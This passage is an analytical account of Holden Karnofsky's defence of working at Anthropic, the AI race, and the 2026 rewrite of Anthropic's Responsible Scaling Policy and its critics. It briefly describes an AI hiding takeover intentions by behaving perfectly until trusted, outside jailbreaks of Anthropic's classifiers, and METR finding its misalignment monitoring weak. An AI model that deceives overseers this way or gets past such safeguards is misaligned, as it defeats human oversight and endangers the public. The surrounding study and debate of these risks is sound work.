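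The third way, informing the world, works even if no competitor changes its behaviour. A company with a popular model can study how people use it and how it behaves, and publish the findings. Karnofsky was especially worried that evidence from a disaster would be lost. Many customers use AI under agreements that require the company to delete every record of the conversation, so an AI could cause serious harm and investigators might blame a person, or never find out what happened. He wanted companies to try compromises, such as storing records securely for a limited time or rewarding customers who share them. This also illustrates the difficulty of his position, because the companies that could preserve the evidence agree to delete it to win business.

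All of this requires a company to stay competitive despite the "safety tax", the field's term for the time and money spent on safety. A few years earlier, Karnofsky had not been sure that Anthropic could manage this. By 2025 he thought it was succeeding, partly because talented people came there to work on safety, which gave it some slack. Wiblin asked what would happen if competition became so fierce that Anthropic had to spend everything on keeping up. Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility" and said he did not know whether the company would still be at the frontier in a few years.

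Wiblin's biggest worry was that the least careful company might determine the outcome. Even if other companies adopted all of Anthropic's methods, a reckless competitor could still build an AI that escapes control, and a terrorist could choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Karnofsky replied that the side with most of the resources usually wins. Police, for example, have to follow many more rules than criminals, yet the rule of law generally survives. As in *Success without dignity*, he hoped that safe AIs would hold the dangerous ones in check. He considered biological weapons the hardest case because they are so hard to defend against. He also said there would be a real problem if the reckless companies were not behind.

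### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who worry about AI see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead. On this view, AI companies would all prefer to slow down, but they keep going only because they fear the others. Joining the race is then wrong in the same way as littering, since one person's litter hardly matters, but the world would be better if everyone who reasoned that way stopped.

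Karnofsky accepted the moral principle but denied that it fits AI. He thought too many of the people building AI do not believe in the dangers, or do not mind them, and do not want to slow down. He thought they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would be more likely to win and could recruit more easily. He also did not expect his own decision to stay out to be matched by similar decisions from people who think so differently. He had made an earlier version of this argument in the *Playbook*, where he wrote that "I can't slow down AI that much by staying out" deserved to be weighed on its merits.

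He then imagined that everyone who shared his fears left the industry. He expected AI progress to slow slightly, mainly because fewer talented people would work on it. Investors and most of the remaining talent would go to the companies that were left. He would have welcomed slower progress in itself, but thought the loss of safety-minded people would outweigh it.

Wiblin suggested that the dilemma might once have been real. In 2019 the main developers were OpenAI and DeepMind, and Anthropic joined them in 2021. Their leaders were all fairly anxious about advanced AI, and each might have slowed down if the others had. Karnofsky agreed that a mass withdrawal ten years earlier would have had a bigger effect, though still a moderate one. He also thought the extra time would have been worth less then, because people were not doing much with it. This makes his argument a stronger defence of taking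 a job at Anthropic in 2025 than of founding the company in 2021.

Wiblin also wondered whether some leaders were hiding their fears and would gladly slow down if everyone spoke up at once. Karnofsky thought he knew enough about what the main players said in private to doubt it. He had always been open about favouring a pause, and it had made little difference. He would be astonished if Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the leading developers in China secretly felt the same way.

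Karnofsky is probably right that Anthropic could not stop the race by leaving it, but Anthropic may still speed it up. A company that loves racing can still race harder when a strong new competitor appears, by raising more money or releasing models sooner. When Wiblin asked whether rivals would feel less pressure without Anthropic, Karnofsky talked mostly about the loss of workers. His own case for Anthropic also assumes that rivals will copy its safety measures and compete with its reputation. If they respond to Anthropic on safety, they presumably respond to its products too.

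The argument also does not weaken the case for regulation. People who do not want to slow down will not do so voluntarily, but a law could make them, and Karnofsky still considered regulation necessary. Wiblin asked why Anthropic did not campaign harder for strict laws. Karnofsky mostly declined to answer because he was not on the policy team, but he said that if the company had backed a licensing system for AI when the idea was popular among safety advocates, it would have lost credibility without getting the system adopted.

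### Trust and the decision to stop

Wiblin said that many people felt "duped and burned" by OpenAI, which had made good-sounding promises as a nonprofit and, by his estimate, had kept perhaps 40% of them in part. He asked why they should trust Anthropic. Karnofsky answered that nobody has to trust an AI company in order to work on AI safety, and that people who want to judge one should compare its whole record with its competitors'. He said he could list twenty responsible things Anthropic had done, but that anyone who relied on a single safeguard, such as an unusual board structure or an "ironclad commitment" in a scaling policy, would be disappointed. Because circumstances change and a promise may come to look like a mistake, he said he would avoid making such promises if he ran an AI company.

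That is sensible advice to outsiders, but it fits poorly with his earlier work. An if-then commitment is meant to fix a company's response before money and competition can affect its judgement. Outsiders who look at the whole record learn how a company has behaved so far, when its decisions have required relatively little sacrifice.

When Wiblin invited questions on Twitter, the most popular by far was which capabilities would make Anthropic halt development and call on others to do the same. Speaking only for himself, and without trying to match company policy, Karnofsky said that no capability alone would decide it. He would keep building even an extremely powerful AI if there was a strong enough case that it was not trying to take over and would do more good than harm. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited damage and there were concrete signs that it wanted to. If an AI might be able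 to take over and might want to, he would consider what a pause could achieve. A pause might be worthwhile if it would lead to serious regulation or persuade other companies to stop, but it might not be if people would just laugh at the "doomers" and carry on.

This follows from his view of the race, but it gives outsiders very little basis for holding a company accountable. They can check whether a model has passed a test more easily than a forecast of the political reaction to a pause. The clear case for stopping may also never arise. Earlier in the same interview, Karnofsky said the best strategy for an AI planning a takeover might be to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of almost everything, and that researchers would then be unlikely to have convincing evidence against it.

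### Joe Carlsmith makes the same move

In November 2025 Carlsmith, another well-known writer on AI risk, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic and gave his reasons in more detail at the time. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the written principles behind it. He thought this might be the best way for him to help.

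Carlsmith's overall judgement was close to Karnofsky's. In the LessWrong copy of the post, he wrote that frontier companies can do some valuable things that others cannot, and that Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. But he was more open about the harm, including Anthropic's part in intensifying the race and bringing dangerous AI closer. He concluded that the good probably outweighed the harm, though with less confidence than he would have liked. He also thought a person could be right to do safety work at a company that was harmful overall, if their own work helped.

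He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and said that Anthropic might well cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also worried that Anthropic was hiring too many of the people who work on AI safety, and acknowledged that he was adding to the problem.

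Some LessWrong readers asked why Carlsmith was willing to take equity when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to release. He agreed the conflict was real. He wanted the money partly to donate and partly for his own freedom and family, but planned to give up the shares if he later decided he should. An Anthropic employee said equity affected their own decisions far less than friends and colleagues did. Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Karnofsky's family could not avoid the conflict by turning down a pay package, because Amodei had held her stake since helping to found the company.

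## The rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy and the dispute on LessWrong, 2026

Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky had started pushing for the change a year earlier, soon after he joined, and he led the work on the new text. He defended it in a long LessWrong post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the day it was released.

### What version 3 changed

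Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3 dropped that commitment. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it had activated in May 2025, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. But it no longer promised to hold back more capable models if it could not meet the stricter standards it had planned for them.

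Anthropic gave three reasons: its tests had not shown clearly when a model became dangerous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report by the think tank RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

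Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the stricter standards as recommendations for the whole industry, listed in a table beside the company's own plans. For example, once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, every developer should make a strong argument that its models would not significantly help anyone, including state-backed hackers and the developer's own chief executive, cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's more modest plan for that stage is to fund ambitious security research, use AI to check the logs of all its critical development work, and test its models' behaviour regularly.

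Anthropic also has to publish two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, which the company may revise. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, estimates the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only staff can use, and explains why the benefits justify that danger. An outside expert has to review a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk.

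Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations. If it had a clear lead in building a model past that threshold, it would wait until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. If all its competitors with such models could make that case, it would match their safety. Both promises depend on good evidence about what competitors are doing, which Karnofsky admitted is very hard to get.

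### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

Karnofsky wrote that when he helped METR develop scaling policies in 2023, he wanted to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about which AI abilities were dangerous. He said a voluntary pause had never been a major part of the plan.

Karnofsky thought the policy had worked best against jailbreaks. Anthropic's researchers had prioritised Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy required strong defences. Engineers then had to build these filters into its products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who should be exempt, and made sure that partner platforms applied the same rules. Karnofsky doubted that all this would have happened without a public goal, though he was unsure it had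 been worth the effort.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned whether it was a success. He believed a determined person could get past any model's defences in about ten hours. His example turned out to involve a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's strongest filters did not cover at the time. One of the people behind the example said they had later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours, and that the weakness had since been fixed. The filters probably make an attack slower and easier to notice, but they may not stop a well-organised group.

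The results on security were more mixed. Anthropic expanded its security work and limited how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a file as large as a model's weights. But employees disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought even skilled colleagues with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard, which he thought Anthropic would probably have met without the new limits. Anthropic had narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders in May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Karnofsky also worried that the focus on weights had distracted from many small, routine improvements.

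The next levels caused the most trouble. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore greatly harm the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not.

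He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, and admitted that such judgements were getting harder and more subjective than it would like. Commercial pressure can most easily influence a decision when the evidence is this unclear.

Karnofsky argued against pausing to warn the world, because a company may spend a long time in a "grey zone", where it can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic explained that its models now passed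 most quick tests of biological knowledge, while laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

Karnofsky expected that a company pausing in the grey zone would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He thought a pause could be right in other circumstances, and had a private document describing some of them. But he had very little confidence that he could turn them into a reliable rule.

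Karnofsky concluded that safety goals should be ambitious but achievable. He wrote that a runner will finish a five-kilometre race faster by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. When Anthropic's staff drew up the Roadmap, they asked the people who would do the work whether each goal was feasible. An employee who endangers a goal risks an annoyed boss and a poor performance review, but the company does not have to stop training models. Karnofsky accepted that this penalty was weaker and that nobody yet knew whether it would be enough.

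The LessWrong user aysja drew the opposite lesson from the grey zone, arguing that if nobody can measure the risk well enough to convince others, AI companies do not know what is safe either and should be more careful. Karnofsky replied that looser rules were not necessarily more reckless, because they could leave Anthropic better placed to reduce risk around the world. His argument gives good reason to doubt that a pause would persuade anyone, but continuing would be no less dangerous if he is right.

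### Was the old policy a promise?

Habryka reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. He had warned them that no AI company could realistically keep out state-backed hackers, and that Anthropic would change the rule before it had to comply. He said that they dismissed these warnings and that some told him he did not understand computer security.

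His written evidence was an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had called scaling policies "pauses done right". A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions under which it "commits to pausing" were very clear, and accused the critic of not reading the policy.

Hubinger now said he had only been describing the text, which did state the conditions, and had not promised that it would never change. Since governments had become extremely unlikely to turn scaling policies into law, he thought it made sense for the new policy to rely on transparency instead.

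Habryka responded with an analogy in which LessWrong assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and sends the messages to strangers. The user would not be satisfied to hear that the first answer had been accurate at the time. The comparison is fair because the critic had asked what Anthropic would do, and the word "commits" invited people to rely on the answer.

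According to aysja, many people had relied on the earlier policy, some of them in choosing their careers, and had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the commitment to pause. Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of policy was bound to change dramatically, as other projects of his had. He thought there was probably some truth in the complaint, but was surprised by how few people could say who had promised what and who had acted on it.

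Ruben Bloom, the LessWrong moderator who had reposted Karnofsky's essays in 2021, did give an example, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In 2022, Anthropic employees had told Bloom not to worry so much because the company would not push the frontier of AI. After the company abandoned that position, they pointed to the scaling policy instead. Bloom's and Habryka's accounts are good evidence that employees gave this impression, and Karnofsky accepted in his post that Anthropic was responsible for it. The accounts are much weaker evidence of how many people made important decisions because of the impression.

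### Had Karnofsky changed his position?

Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments on the subject he had found clear and consistent. Another reader disagreed because Karnofsky had written an essay in favour of if-then commitments. Karnofsky replied that his earlier writing had presented such commitments as a route to regulation and had generally discussed escape clauses too.

Karnofsky's earlier texts mostly support him. In *We're Not Ready* he hoped that scaling policies would build a consensus for regulation, and his 2024 essay on if-then commitments included an escape clause. But he now thought binding promises were harder to get right than he had once believed. He also backed away from METR's version of the escape clause, which he had recommended to readers in 2024. He now thought that its requirement to publicly admit immediate danger had assumed tests would give much clearer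 answers than they did.

He was less accurate about Anthropic's record. He wrote that the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but the 2023 version contained only its narrow exception for extreme emergencies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces the broader exception to the second version, in October 2024. That exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was reaching a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, but only if Anthropic also pressed the American government to act. Under version 3, Anthropic can go ahead before any rival reaches the threshold, unless Anthropic has a clear lead.

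### Regulation and money

Near the end of his post, Karnofsky agreed that "We can't leave this up to the companies". One commenter wished he had made this point much more prominently. Another wanted Dario Amodei to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable, rather than treating political will as something Anthropic could not affect. A defender of Anthropic answered that the company supported regulation, funded political groups that favoured it, and had opposed attempts to stop American states from passing their own AI laws. A critic replied that none of this would force Anthropic to make a sacrifice it wanted to avoid.

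Williams and Freund made a milder version of the same criticism. They argued that if Anthropic cannot be safe alone because its rivals will not slow down, it should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. Karnofsky's own reasoning supports this. He wrote that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, which gives a leading company good reason to propose one. Unlike a pause, campaigning for a law would not require Anthropic to fall behind first.

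Habryka thought the whole strategy of conditional commitments had failed. He wanted people to campaign for measures to slow AI directly, such as a moratorium on new data centres or legal liability for developers whose AI causes harm. Karnofsky replied that the lack of political will was even stronger evidence against campaigns for an immediate pause. The laws passed so far support his approach, at least in part. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks much like scaling policies. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the liability bill that Habryka cited as the nearest thing to a success. But Karnofsky conceded that no law had come close to requiring a pause.

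One reader was astonished that people wrote such long replies without mentioning money. The reader pointed out that Amodei would become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and so would Karnofsky through his wife. Karnofsky had opened *We're Not Ready* by disclosing his marriage and its financial consequences, but he opened the 2026 post by saying only that the views were his own. Disclosure mattered more this time because he was defending the removal of a rule that could have forced his wife's company to stop.

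### Two outside assessments

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued on 1 April that Anthropic had broken important promises and should lose some trust for it, even if abandoning them was the right decision. He also thanked the company for admitting the change early instead of quietly rewriting the rules just before releasing a dangerous model. He said he would now treat the policy as a statement of intentions, and he asked Anthropic's staff to stop calling such statements commitments. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real cost to itself.

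Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep the promise but use the exception, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the last option because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its own models added little danger. They also valued the Risk Reports because a model can be dangerous before its public release. They worried most that Anthropic would still be grading its own work, and that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the extra transparency. They suggested some easy promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

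### Revisions and reviews, April to December 2026

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the trust that helps oversee Anthropic request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
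| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrowed the threshold for automated research; reduced the staff entitled to see unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200; required Anthropic to disclose when it removes information |

The threshold for automated research proved especially hard to define. Under version 3.4, a company's AI reaches it if the AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The AI also reaches it if AI progress doubles in speed, or is expected to, in a way that plausibly owes much to automation and is likely to accelerate further. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times more effective each year, the doubled rate would be 81 times (9 × 9). Steady progress does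 not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI's help.

One of the Roadmap's goals was to build an internal system that could find as many serious jailbreaks as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic paid to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This fits Karnofsky's view that realistic goals get work done, though Anthropic judged its own success.

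Outside scrutiny also increased. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could remove narrow pieces of confidential information from their reports but could not veto them. Five days later, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, because of examples missing from the public version. Karnofsky had hoped for outside reviews before the policy made them compulsory, and this one left Anthropic in something like the grey zone he had described.

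By November, the rewrite had practical consequences. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told prospective investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Karnofsky had feared that an earlier version of this threshold, among others, would require a pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic would probably have had to slow down, meet a security standard he thought was out of reach, or use the policy's exception.

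On 18 November, a public statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the pause commitment. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

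Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also proposed principles for AI legislation. Version 3 contains no general duty to pause, so the decision gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without one. But halting general release does not in itself stop a company from training more powerful models or using them internally, and the old promise had also covered training. By early December the pause had lasted only a few days, too short to meet Mowshowitz's test.
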